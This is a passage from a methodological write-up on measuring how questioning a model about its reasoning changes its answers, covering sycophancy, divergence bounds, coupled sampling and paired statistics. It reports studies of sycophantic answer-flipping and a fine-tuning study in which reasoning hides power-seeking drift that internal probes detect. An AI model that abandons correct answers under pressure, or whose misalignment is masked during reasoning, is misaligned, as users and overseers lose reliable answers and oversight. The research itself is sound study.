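Claude's accuracy rose by half a point, although 19 of its answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Saadat and Nemzer interpret Gemini's gain as selective correction of mistakes, but a split of 7 to 2 could easily occur by chance. With so few discordant pairs, one task can change whether the result is significant. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with a split of 8 to 1, which differs from Gemini's by one task and has an exact p-value of 0.039.

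Saadat and Nemzer also combine the results into a robustness score. A question earns 2 points if both answers are right, 1 if only one is right and 0 if neither is. The total equals the number of right first answers plus the number of right second answers, so it doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction, although they say it reflects the full pattern of changes. Claude would have received the same score with 1 repair and no losses.

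### Comparing with a branch that is asked again

A before-and-after comparison has no unquestioned branch, so it counts every change as an effect of the challenge. Suppose a model solves each of 100 tasks 80% of the time and answers each one in two separate conversations. On average, 16 answers will go from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. The model appears to change 20% of its right answers to wrong ones and correct 80% of its wrong answers, although nobody challenged it. The correction rate is higher only because there were fewer wrong answers at first.

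In a real conversation, the first answer stays in the context, which usually makes the model more likely to repeat it. Researchers therefore need to measure how often answers change without a challenge. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, did this in about 760,000 replayed conversations with eleven commercial models. Each contained a question, an answer, and a user message that pushed back and asked for the answer again. The control removed only the pushback. They defined the effect as the share of answers that changed with the pushback minus the share that changed without it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share that changed without pushback reached 26% on some arithmetic problems, and a simple before-and-after count would have included all of these changes in the effect of the pushback.

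They also replayed answers that the model gave only occasionally. Most models tended to return to their more common answer, almost regardless of what the user said. So a wrong answer that came from an unlucky draw can look like a mistake that the follow-up corrected.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) compared several follow-up messages sent after identical first answers. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that initially answered 59.5% of 200 trivia questions correctly.

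| Follow-up message | Repairs | Losses | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly." | 4 | 12 | 55.5% |
| Answer again, but change only if sure of an error | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Challenge with no alternative answer | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| Challenge that supplies the correct answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |

The challenge with no alternative reduced accuracy by 29.5 points compared with the first answers and by 25.5 points compared with "Again, briefly.", so asking again accounts for 4 points of the apparent effect. The second message in the table is a poor control because it discourages changes. A McNemar test between two follow-ups requires data on whether the model was right after each of them, for every question. These counts don't provide that because each row compares a follow-up with the first answer.

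Across the models and datasets that Tran retained, supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again. A neutral question about reasoning doesn't supply an answer, so it may fix few factual errors. It could help more on tasks where the model can check its work, which is hard to do with short trivia answers.

### Challenges and neutral questions

"Are you sure?" suggests that the answer may be wrong. "What led you to rule out option C?" need not, although a model may still take it as a hint. The results of these experiments are therefore not estimates of the questioning effect, and they do not carry over reliably even from one challenge to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely reacted to "Are you sure?", but when Saadat and Nemzer replaced it with "You are wrong!", the model's correct answers fell from 131 to 49. With the same change, GPT-5.2 fell only from 133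 to 114.

Huang and Zhang found the same problem in newer models. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict on moral dilemmas 38 points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. The ten models' rankings under the two kinds of message were essentially unrelated.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) used McNemar's exact test to compare follow-up messages on the same questions. This is close to comparing questioned and unquestioned branches, except that both branches contain a follow-up. "Are you sure?" changed more right answers than an emotional appeal did in a Qwen model, and fewer in a Llama model. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

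An argument can change a model's answer even when the user expresses no doubt. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. The models then abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points. A bad argument in the model's own reply to a question might have a similar effect, but the study did not test this. It also kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so it could not record wrong answers being corrected.

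### What accuracy misses

If a model solves 98% of tasks in U, questioning can raise its accuracy by at most 2 points. If it is guessing, its accuracy has little room to fall, so Laban and colleagues excluded model-task combinations with initial accuracy less than 5 points above chance. Changes in flip rates have the same limits. In the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, telling models that they had written the argument raised the flip rate by 19 points for a model that had been abandoning 64% of its right answers, but by only half a point for one already abandoning 97.3%.

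Dropping the easy tasks can discard much of the effect. Huang and Zhang sampled each model's verdict on each of 240 moral dilemmas 21 times before applying any pressure. A mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger where the verdicts were closely divided than where all 21 agreed. But all 21 agreed on most dilemmas, and in the three most affected models these dilemmas contributed about half of the total effect. Reporting results by difficulty, measured in separate runs of U, keeps the easy tasks in the analysis and still shows where the effect is largest.

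Changing one wrong answer to another also leaves accuracy the same. In the invented example, both branches answer 132 tasks incorrectly. If the model chose a different wrong option in 40 of them, the branches would disagree on 88 tasks, not 48. These changes matter to someone who wants to know whether questioning changes behaviour, even though they don't matter to someone who needs correct answers. The experimenter can count them separately and compare the result with the same count for two runs of U.

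On yes-or-no tasks, a general shift towards one answer can look like a change in ability. Huang and Zhang found that pressure shifted models towards "no". If questioning did the same, accuracy would fall on a test where most correct answers are "yes" and rise on one where most are "no". Laban and colleagues found a similar imbalance when GPT-4 changed its answer about whether a summary was consistent with its source: about 95% of the changes were from "inconsistent" to "consistent". Using equal numbers of each correct answer, and reporting accuracy separately for each, would reveal such a shift.

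The length of the reply to the question can also affect accuracy. In the FlipFlop experiment, responses to challenges had a median length of 36 words, compared with 10 for first responses. A control exchange matches the length of the reply, but the model does not work on the task in it. To test whether a gain in Q comes from extra computation, the experimenter can add a branch in which the model continues working on the task for the same number of tokens.

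Reading the replies may also help. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that one model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. The experimenter should also record each branch's token and tool-call counts, since branches with similar accuracy can differ in effort, as the forks from *Think or Remember* did.

### Grading free-form answers

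Essays, summaries and plans have no single correct answer for a script to match, and a script can misscore even short answers. Tran's main scoring method accepted any response that contained the correct answer, including one that named it only to reject it. When Mistral-7B received a note containing the correct answer, this method counted 71% of its persistent errors as repaired. A model that read the responses counted 25%. Questioning could cause the same problem in the questioned branch only, because a model that has just explained its reasoning may discuss more of the options it rejected.

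A human or model grader, like a model that sorts responses into categories, should not see the inserted question. The grader should see only the original task and the final answer. Saadat and Nemzer marked answers without knowing which model had written them. Phrases such as "as I explained above" can still identify the branch, but telling the model in both branches to write a self-contained final answer avoids most of them. Any later editing must follow the same rule in both branches. The experimenter then shuffles the answers, has them graded against one rubric, and asks the grader to guess the branch for a sample. If the guesses are better than chance, the blinding has failed.

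Model graders add a source of error that ordinary confidence intervals leave out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated how much scores vary with the choice of judge, the wording of its prompt and other settings. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those corrected for this variation. In the safety application, differences between judges made up 44% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular items added another 17%.

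Adding more tasks does not solve this problem. Messing's simulated evaluations used up to 2,000 comparisons between pairs of chatbot responses, with one judge and one prompt per evaluation. The share of ordinary 95% intervals that contained the average over all judges and prompts fell to 78% at 2,000 comparisons, because each interval narrowed around the result for its own judge and prompt as the sample grew.

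Messing's figures do not transfer directly to a questioning effect. If one judge grades both branches equally strictly, its strictness cancels out of Q minus U. Bias remains if the judge treats the two kinds of answer differently, for example by rewarding the longer or more cautious answers that questioning might produce. Messing acknowledges that the method does not capture interactions between a judge and the system it grades, a closely related problem. Calculating the questioning effect separately for each of several judges is a practical check. If the effect's sign or size depends on the judge, an interval based on one judge understates the uncertainty.

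Several judges can still share the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine models from seven model families with the majority view of 100 human annotators on language-inference tasks. Because the models tended to be wrong on the same items, the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. Its majority vote was no better than its best single member, within the margin of error. Agreement among model judges is therefore weak evidence that they score Q and U fairly. Having people grade a sample from both branches blind is a more independent check.

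## How the four measures relate and why they can disagree

A model's activations determine its logits, the logits determine how likely the model is to write each possible text, the text contains an answer, and the answer is right or wrong. The four measures apply to different points in this process. Each step discards information, so a question can have a clear effect on an early measure and none on a later one. An effect can also grow from one step to the next.

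### What each step discards

A difference at a middle layer changes the next token's logits only if the remaining layers pass it on, and they may not use it or may cancel it. Attention, which lets a model use information from earlier positions, can also carry the difference to later tokens. A difference can therefore leave the next token unchanged but affect one a hundred tokens later.

Sampling then picks one token from the probabilities, so a single run may not show a shift that many resamples would reveal. If the model always takes its most likely token, even resampling may not reveal the shift. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that, in this case, disturbances too small to change the top token at any step leave the whole text unchanged.

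*ProvenAI* (2026) compares a full context with one that lacks a piece of evidence, and proves a related result for this kind of decoding. If the model gives its top token a probability of at least 1 − ε in the full context, and a different token is most likely without the evidence, the KL at that token is at least 2(½ − ε)². With ε = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.32 nats. The reverse does not hold. If the top token's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the KL is 0.092 nats, but the model still writes the same token.

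The final answer omits how the model reached it, including how long the model took and what its reasoning covered. The score also omits which wrong answer the model gave. Reducing an answer distribution to one number can lose information in the same way. Li and colleagues compared three versions of the outcome they used to find influential tokens. Two kept whole distributions, and the third kept only the likelihood of the written answer. The third found fewer of the tokens whose replacement changed whether the answer was correct.

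### Three inequalities

Because the text determines the answer, the KL between full continuations splits into two parts:

KL_text = KL_answers + Σₐ q(a) × KL(texts that end in answer a)

The second part measures how differently the two branches write when they reach the same answer. It can't be negative, so the KL between answers can't exceed the KL between texts. In the earlier example with "Wait" and "So", it accounts for 0.133 of the 0.154 nats.

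Pinsker's inequality connects KL with total variation distance:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

The square root appears because KL grows with the square of a small difference in probability. In the running example, a KL of 0.030 nats limits the total variation distance to at most 0.123, and the actual value is 0.12.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two branches give to any set of answers. The correct answers are one such set, so the difference in accuracy on an item can't exceed it. Together, the inequalities give

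|accuracy_Q − accuracy_U| ≤ TV_answers ≤ √(KL_answers/2) ≤ √(KL_text/2)

If A is the right answer in the running example, accuracy falls by 12 points, the largest change possible given the total variation distance. If C is right, accuracy rises by only 2 points. Over many items, the change in average accuracy can't exceed the average total variation distance, and it may be much smaller because gains and losses cancel.

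The inequalities can also be used to find mistakes in the analysis. If the two answer distributions for an item have a total variation distance of 0.05, but its accuracy differs by 15 points over the same runs, the extraction and marking scripts are handling the runs inconsistently.

The last bound is often too loose to be useful for long texts. It allows a change of 100 points once the text KL reaches 2 nats, which a 1,000-token response does at an average of only 0.002 nats per token. No comparable bound applies to activations, because the effect of a difference of a given size depends on its direction and on how later layers process it.

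### Why next-token KL does not limit the final answer

The chain rule splits sequence KL into one term per token. The next-token KL is only the first term, and it puts no limit on the others. Suppose the next-token KL is zero and both branches open with "So" 99% of the time. Forty tokens later, the model either solves an equation or tries out values, and it solves the equation in 80% of runs in Q and 30% in U. If solving the equation always leads to answer A and trying values always leads to B, the share of A answers differs by 50 points between the branches, and an experimenter who measured only the first token would miss the difference.

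Many small differences can also add up. One thousand tokens with a KL of 0.001 nats each give a text KL of 1 nat, which allows accuracy to change by up to 71 points.

Small early differences sometimes have large consequences. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of an agent on the same task whose reasoning diverged at token 94 and ended in opposite outcomes. It reports such divergence even at a temperature of zero. The position of a difference may also matter. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a reasoning model with a version compressed to 3 bits per parameter. The average KL was highest at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", many of which open a new line of reasoning. A shift at one of these words could affect the answer more than an equal shift at a comma.

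Token probabilities and sampled answers should agree when the model answers without reasoning first. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the probabilities from one pass through the model matched the distribution of sampled immediate answers almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.982. Reasoning before answering concentrated probability on the leading answer for two-thirds of questions. This could turn a small difference between branches into a large one.

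### A case where activations and log-odds agree

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured activations and log-odds in 22 open-weight models, the largest with 73 billion parameters. The experiment changed an earlier answer in the conversation instead of asking about reasoning, so it shows how the two measures relate but not how large the effect of questioning is.

Each conversation began with a yes-or-no question, such as "Is chess a sport?", about one of 120 subjects. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer, then asked a different question about the same subject, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?" In all 3,600 question pairs, the two versions of the conversation differed by exactly one token. The outcome was the shift in the log-odds of answering "Yes" to the second question.

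For each question, Armstrong also subtracted the activations at an inserted "No" from those at an inserted "Yes". The more similar two questions' difference vectors were, the more the first answer tended to shift the second towards it. The rank correlation between this similarity and the log-odds shift ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models. Armstrong chose the layer using half of the subjects and tested it on the other half. The correlation was still 0.27 to 0.68 after controlling for similarity in the questions' wording and in the activations before the answer.

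Armstrong then tested whether the activation difference causes the shift. For each model, Armstrong averaged the vectors of many questions into one shared direction and held the activations' projection on it constant across a band of layers. At most 17% of the log-odds shift remained in any model. Doing the same with a random direction left 75% to 106% of the shift in the instruction-tuned models. But in five models, the edit along the shared direction also reversed between 17% and 70% of the answers to questions asked on their own.

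Even here, how far the first answer moved the activations along the shared direction barely predicted the size of the log-odds shift, with correlations from −0.14 to 0.29. How the second answer changed with movement along that direction mattered more, and this could change with the system prompt. In one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first answer shifted the second towards it in 12% of pairs when the prompt described a survey respondent and in 81% when it described an assistant.

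The agreement was also closest where behaviour was hardest to change. In the instruction-tuned models, the average correlation was 0.75 for second questions that the model answered with at least 99% confidence when asked alone, and 0.53 for those below 90%. About two-thirds of the tested pairs were in the first group, where confidence is so saturated that even a sizeable log-odds shift may barely change the answers. All answers were single words, without reasoning, so the experiment did not test whether the agreement would hold after a long chain of thought.

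### A case where internal readings and answers part

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested what happens when a model does reason. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan then asked the model 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether it would take more resources or influence than its task required, and counted an answer as aligned if the model declined to take more.

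Kaplan also measured how far the model's activations had moved along a direction associated with power-seeking. The table compares each version with one fine-tuned only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Internal reading, as a share of its full shift | Change in aligned answers, reasoning off | Change in aligned answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | −4.7 points | 0.0 points |
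| 50% | 49% | −15.0 points | −0.9 points |
| 75% | 71% | −30.4 points | −1.2 points |
| 90% | 94% | −36.1 points | −8.7 points |
| 100% | 100% | −42.9 points | −12.1 points |

With reasoning off, the answers changed along with the internal reading, but with reasoning on, they showed no detectable change until 90% of the training data was harmful. Kaplan took the internal reading with reasoning off, which may be one reason it agrees with the answers given without reasoning. Readings taken during the reasoning could have shown where the difference disappeared.

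A little reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate run with the 75% version, aligned answers were 20.9 points lower without reasoning but only 4.7 points lower after at most 256 tokens of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to reduce the shift, though the reduction was smaller and less certain.

Kaplan offers three explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore the effects of the model's original safety training. Finally, reasoning raised the share of aligned answers even in the version trained on correct advice, from 84.4% to 96.7%, which leaves less room for a difference to show.

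Kaplan argues that this ceiling can't account for a 30-point gap, and a rough calculation supports that. Without reasoning, the 75% version gave aligned answers 57.4% of the time and the correct-advice version 87.8%, a gap of about 1.7 in log-odds. With reasoning on, the correct-advice version scored 96.6%. The same log-odds gap below that score would be about 12 points, ten times the observed gap.

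Kaplan's results come from two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and from a single training run for most levels of harmful data. The internal reading was not specific to harm. Training on correct advice alone moved it about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the answers less aligned. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, which does not reason before answering, the answers and internal reading moved together.

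Fine-tuning also changes a model's parameters, whereas a question changes only its context, so another of Kaplan's tests is closer to a branch comparison. Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the original Qwen model's context, written as if the model had given the answers itself. The model's share of aligned answers stayed within 1 point of its share after 100 correct exchanges, but it ran out of tokens on 55 of 790 test questions, compared with none after the correct exchanges. A change of context can thus affect whether a model finishes answering, with little effect on the share of its answers that are aligned.

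### When only the activations change

In Martorell and Bianchi's experiment, an unrelated question shifted the probe readings as much as a question about the model's state did. An experimenter who finds a difference between the branches therefore first has to check that a control exchange does not produce the same difference. A difference specific to the question may still not appear in the measured output, because later layers may cancel it or never use it, or because it may affect only later tokens. The answer may also be so certain that a real shift in log-odds barely changes its probability.

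In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs of cancellation after editing a model's activations. They added a direction for a concept, such as bread, to the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as it processed the start of a conversation. They then removed the direction and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The probability that the model would answer "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one.

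The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the final layers. Training that discourages unusual claims or the rarity of such claims in the original training text could explain the drop, but the researchers tested neither. When they added a document on how a model might detect an injection, the final probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, compared with 0.8% without one.

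In a branch comparison, the log-odds shift shows whether the model's certainty is hiding the effect. If the shift is also near zero, the logit lens can help separate the remaining explanations. A difference between Q and U that appears in the middle layers and fades near the end suggests cancellation. If no difference appears at any layer, the experimenter can copy the activation from Q into the same position in U and compare the probabilities of later tokens over identical text. A change in those probabilities would show that the model uses the difference later, while no change would suggest that it doesn't, at least for that text.

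### When probabilities change but answers do not

The shift may be only a change in wording. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for behavioural differences between models at the tokens where the KL between them was highest. It found mainly formatting habits, such as whether a model wrote mathematics between single or double dollar signs. In a branch comparison, computing KL over only the answer tokens shows whether formatting accounts for the shift.

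The shift may also be real but too small to see in the counts. If the next token is the answer, the experimenter can use its probabilities to calculate how much the answer distribution should change, then check whether there were enough resamples to detect that change.

A third possibility is that the model starts differently but reaches the same answers. To test this, the experimenter can write the same opening word, such as "Wait", into both branches and resample, then repeat with "So". If all four sets of runs give similar answers, the opening does not affect the answer. If "Wait" and "So" lead to different answers but the overall answer distributions of Q and U still match, the question must have a second effect later in the text that offsets the effect of the changed opening.

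### When answers change but accuracy does not

Answers can change without changing accuracy, because gains and losses may cancel or the model may switch between wrong answers. The changes may also be no more frequent than between two runs of U. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that the KL between a model and its compressed version correlates well with the number of answers that become right or wrong. Later work cited in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that KL tracks the amount of disagreement between two models, but not its direction. A large KL is therefore no reason to expect a change in accuracy.

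*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) suppressed a single word of the prompt while Qwen-3.5-4B solved school mathematics problems. The final answer changed on 23.0% of the affected problems. It went from wrong to right on 13.5% and from right to wrong on 4.6%, so the other 4.9% must have gone from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy rose by only 8.9 points because the losses offset some of the gains and switches between wrong answers don't affect accuracy.

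With several resamples per item, the experimenter can compare the change in the correct answer's probability with the total variation distance. If that probability rises a lot on some items and falls a lot on others, gains and losses are cancelling. If it hardly changes but the total variation distance is large, the model is switching between wrong answers. Comparing two sets of runs from U shows how large both numbers would be by chance.

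### When accuracy changes without a next-token shift

The most likely explanation is that the question affects a decision later in the reasoning. Alternatively, the model may run out of tokens more often in Q, as Kaplan's model did after the harmful exchanges, or write its answers in a form that the marking script misreads. With few items, the difference may also be due to chance.

The experimenter can rule out the practical problems by counting unfinished runs and marking a sample by hand. To find a later effect, they can follow *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), which stopped the reasoning after each step and made the model answer immediately. Doing this for several runs of each branch shows when the branches' answers begin to differ. If they begin to differ halfway through the reasoning, the effect occurs there. If the immediate answers agree until the end,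 the difference more likely comes from unfinished runs or marking.

The gap may still appear later than its cause, because immediate answers can miss the effect of a plan until the model carries it out, as they did in the base-16 problem from Bogdan and colleagues. With an open-weight model, the experimenter can also train a probe to predict the answer from the activations at each step. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared the two methods on general-knowledge questions. When they disagreed early in the reasoning, the immediate answer was right more often for DeepSeek-R1, but the probe was right more often for GPT-OSS. Since neither method is always more accurate, a gap that appears at the same step in both is stronger evidence of where the branches separate.

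## Paired statistics and sample sizes

An evaluator usually wants to know whether asking a model about its reasoning changes its answers on tasks of a certain kind. A single task isn't enough to show this, so they run both branches on many tasks. They have to decide how many tasks to use, how many times to run each one and which statistical test to apply.

### The item is the unit of pairing

A model's answers usually vary much more between items than between Q and U on the same item. A model might answer A 90% of the time on one item and 20% on another, while questioning moves each share by a few points. Subtracting U from Q within each item removes these baseline differences and leaves the effect of questioning. Suppose U's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across items. If Q and U each used a different set of 50 items, the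 choice of items alone would give the mean difference a standard error of about 5.8 points. If both used the same 50 items, that standard error would fall to 1.4 points.

Individual runs have no such link, so the seventh run of Q has no more in common with U's seventh run than with U's eighth. An experimenter who matches runs by number and tests 5,000 pairs from 50 items is treating the 50 items as if they were 5,000. If the true effect averages zero over all possible items but varies with an SD of 10 points, that test will report a significant effect about 25% of the time instead of 5%. Averaging each item's runs first avoids this error because each item then supplies only one difference.

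### Coupling the random draws

Run 7 of Q does gain a partner if it uses the same random numbers as run 7 of U. The Gumbel-max trick makes this possible. At each step, the sampler draws a random number gₜ from a Gumbel distribution for every token t and picks the token with the highest value of

ln pₜ + gₜ

Each token is chosen with probability exactly pₜ, as in ordinary sampling. To couple two runs, the experimenter uses the same random values g for both at each step. This doesn't change either branch's answer distribution.

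With coupling, the chosen token changes only if another token has become more likely relative to it. In the running example, A becomes less likely relative to every other answer. If the answers are single tokens, a coupled run of Q therefore picks A only when the paired run of U does. The paired runs agree 88% of the time, compared with 42% for independent runs, and detecting the 12-point fall takes about 58 pairs of runs instead of 267.

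In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) measured how much coupling reduces the number of samples needed to compare different models. On multiple-choice computer science questions, coupling two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters gave the same precision with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models, but there was none for very different ones. Two branches of one model may be very similar, which favours coupling. But many of the tested answers were a single letter or number, and an experimenter who has access to the probability of a one-token answer doesn't need to sample at all.

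Coupling is likely to help with short answers but do little after long reasoning, because coupled texts diverge as they get longer. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve in the first sentence of a story and replayed the same noise through the same model. The new story matched the old one for a few sentences, then took a different course and ended differently. Across 4,000 edited texts, replayed noise still produced continuations closer to the original than fresh noise did. In a branch comparison, one extra word early in Q would shift all the later noise by one position, so each random number would apply to a different choice.

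The experimenter has to reset the random number generator to the same state in both branches where the reply of interest begins. Starting both branches from the same seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws, is not enough, because the replies to the question and to the control exchange usually differ in length and so use different numbers of draws. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) is the closest published example of this. It records the noise behind a piece of student writing, changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise in the same model. If nobody recorded the noise, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) can infer suitable values from the finished text.

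How much coupling reduces the number of runs needed depends on the correlation ρ between partners. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that coupled runs give the same precision as about 1/(1 − ρ) times as many independent runs when the two outcomes have equal variance. In Sharma's economic simulator, shared seeds gave correlations of 0.68 to 0.99, apparently because the seed largely determined which tax regime the simulation settled into. A seed has no such lasting effect on texts that diverge after a few words. A negative correlation would make coupling worse than independent runs, so the experimenter should estimate ρ within items in a small pilot.

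Seeds should match between Q and U within an item but differ between items and between resamples. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tended to get right or wrong together. Twelve sets of runs with a separate seed for each answer showed no detectable groups. When all the questions in a pass shared one seed, groups appeared, mostly according to the letter of the correct answer, because a random draw that favoured "B" did so in many questions at once. These shared errors don't average out across items, and the usual standard error doesn't account for them.

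### Paired and clustered standard errors

The standard method for comparing two models on the same questions also works for two branches. For each item i, dᵢ is the difference between Q and U after averaging over resamples, and d̄ is the mean of these differences over N items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired standard error already used for log-odds shifts. The standard error of d̄ is then s/√N, where s is the SD of the differences.

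The formula uses only the item differences, so it applies equally to two models and to one model in two contexts. Pairing reduces the error to the extent that both sides do well and badly on the same items. Two branches of one model should be more alike in this respect than two different models, so pairing should help more when comparing branches.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Reading tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, and branch experiments break it by taking several forks from one transcript. For such clusters, Miller gives

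SE = (1/N) √[ Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄) )² ]

The experimenter adds up the deviations within each cluster, squares each total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by N. Unrelated deviations largely cancel within a cluster, so the result stays close to the ordinary standard error. If the deviations in a cluster tend to share a sign, the totals are large and so is the standard error.

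Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test; 1.88 times on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages; and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. At a ratio of 3.05, a test needs about nine times as many questions to reach the precision that the ordinary formula gives. These ratios are for the scores of single models. The ratio for a questioning effect may be smaller, because subtracting U from Q removes the difficulty shared by questions about the same passage, but it will exceed 1 if questioning affects the items in a cluster in similar ways.

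The experimenter should cluster forks by the transcript they branch from and paraphrases by their underlying question. The closest measured case to paraphrases is MGSM's translations of the same question. If several transcripts begin from the same question, the experimenter should cluster by question, because this also accounts for the similarity among forks of each transcript.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. With a single cluster, the deviations add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. With fewer than about 30 clusters of similar size, it is safer to average the effect within each cluster and treat the averages as the data.

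The wording of the question about reasoning needs to be treated separately from the items because every item shares it. Asking "What led you to rule out option C?" on 500 items gives a precise estimate for that wording only. A claim about questioning in general requires several wordings, and the number of wordings limits the precision of that claim, as does the number of items.

### Prediction noise and data noise

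Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the uncertainty in a comparison into prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and averaging over more answers reduces it. Data noise arises because the test uses a limited set of questions, and only adding more test questions reduces it. In a branch comparison, prediction noise is the variation between repeated samples for the same item, while data noise arises because the true effect of questioning differs from item to item.

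Wang illustrates the gains with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half of them.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
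| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone helps modestly, but together they reduce the smallest significant difference by a factor of roughly three to five. The last column shows the smallest observed difference that gives p < 0.05. If the true difference is that large, the experiment will detect it only about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 1.4 times larger, so 2 to 4 points becomes about 3 to 6.

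Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. For two training runs from the same starting model, tested on software tasks, it was about one-sixth of that from prediction noise. Wang did not test branches, but they share all their parameters, so the ratio of data noise to prediction noise might well be as low for them. A question that affected only certain kinds of item would raise that ratio.

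Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove prediction noise because some of the noise may reappear as data noise. Near a temperature of zero, for example, an item whose probability of A falls from 0.55 to 0.45 seems to change completely. Using next-token probabilities, where they suit the task, avoids this distortion.

### Dividing runs between items and resamples

The two kinds of noise determine how best to spend a budget. Let the true effect on item i be δᵢ, with variance τ² across items. The experimenter runs each branch K times and observes

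dᵢ = δᵢ + eᵢ

where the sampling error eᵢ has a variance of [p_Q(1 − p_Q) + p_U(1 − p_U)]/K. Averaging over N independent items divides both variances by N, which gives

Var(d̄) = τ²/N + [p_Q(1 − p_Q) + p_U(1 − p_U)]/(NK)

If the probabilities differ between items, the bracket is an average over items. More items reduce both terms, but more resamples reduce only the second. Coupling partners subtracts twice their covariance from the bracket.

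Suppose τ is 10 points, the probabilities are near 0.5 and the experimenter does 5,000 runs per branch. The bracket is then 0.5, and the second term is 0.5/5,000 = 0.0001 however the experimenter divides the runs among items. With 50 items, the first term is 0.01/50 = 0.0002, so the standard error is √0.0003, or 1.73 points. Multiplying by 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) gives the effect detectable at 80% power.

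| Items | Resamples per item and branch | Standard error | Detectable average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 1.73 points | 4.8 points |
| 500 | 10 | 1.10 points | 3.1 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1.01 points | 2.8 points |

Increasing the number of items from 50 to 500 reduces the noise considerably, but a further increase to 5,000 has little effect because nearly all the noise remaining at 500 items comes from resampling. The example assumes that τ is about one-seventh of the per-run noise (0.10 against √0.5), close to the one-sixth that Wang found for related training runs. If the effect varied more between items, spreading the runs over more items would help more.

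If the experimenter cares only about 50 particular items, such as a fixed safety test, the first term disappears and the detectable effect is 2.8 points. The conclusion then applies only to those items.

Writing and checking items also takes effort. If preparing one item costs as much as r pairs of runs, the best number of resamples is

K = √( r × [p_Q(1 − p_Q) + p_U(1 − p_U)] / τ² )

In the example, that is about 7 resamples if an item takes as many resources as one pair of runs, and 20 if it takes as many as eight. Running each item at least twice per branch also makes it possible to separate τ² from sampling error.

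Rearranging the variance formula gives the number of items needed to detect an average effect δ:

N = 7.84 × (τ² + [p_Q(1 − p_Q) + p_U(1 − p_U)]/K) / δ²

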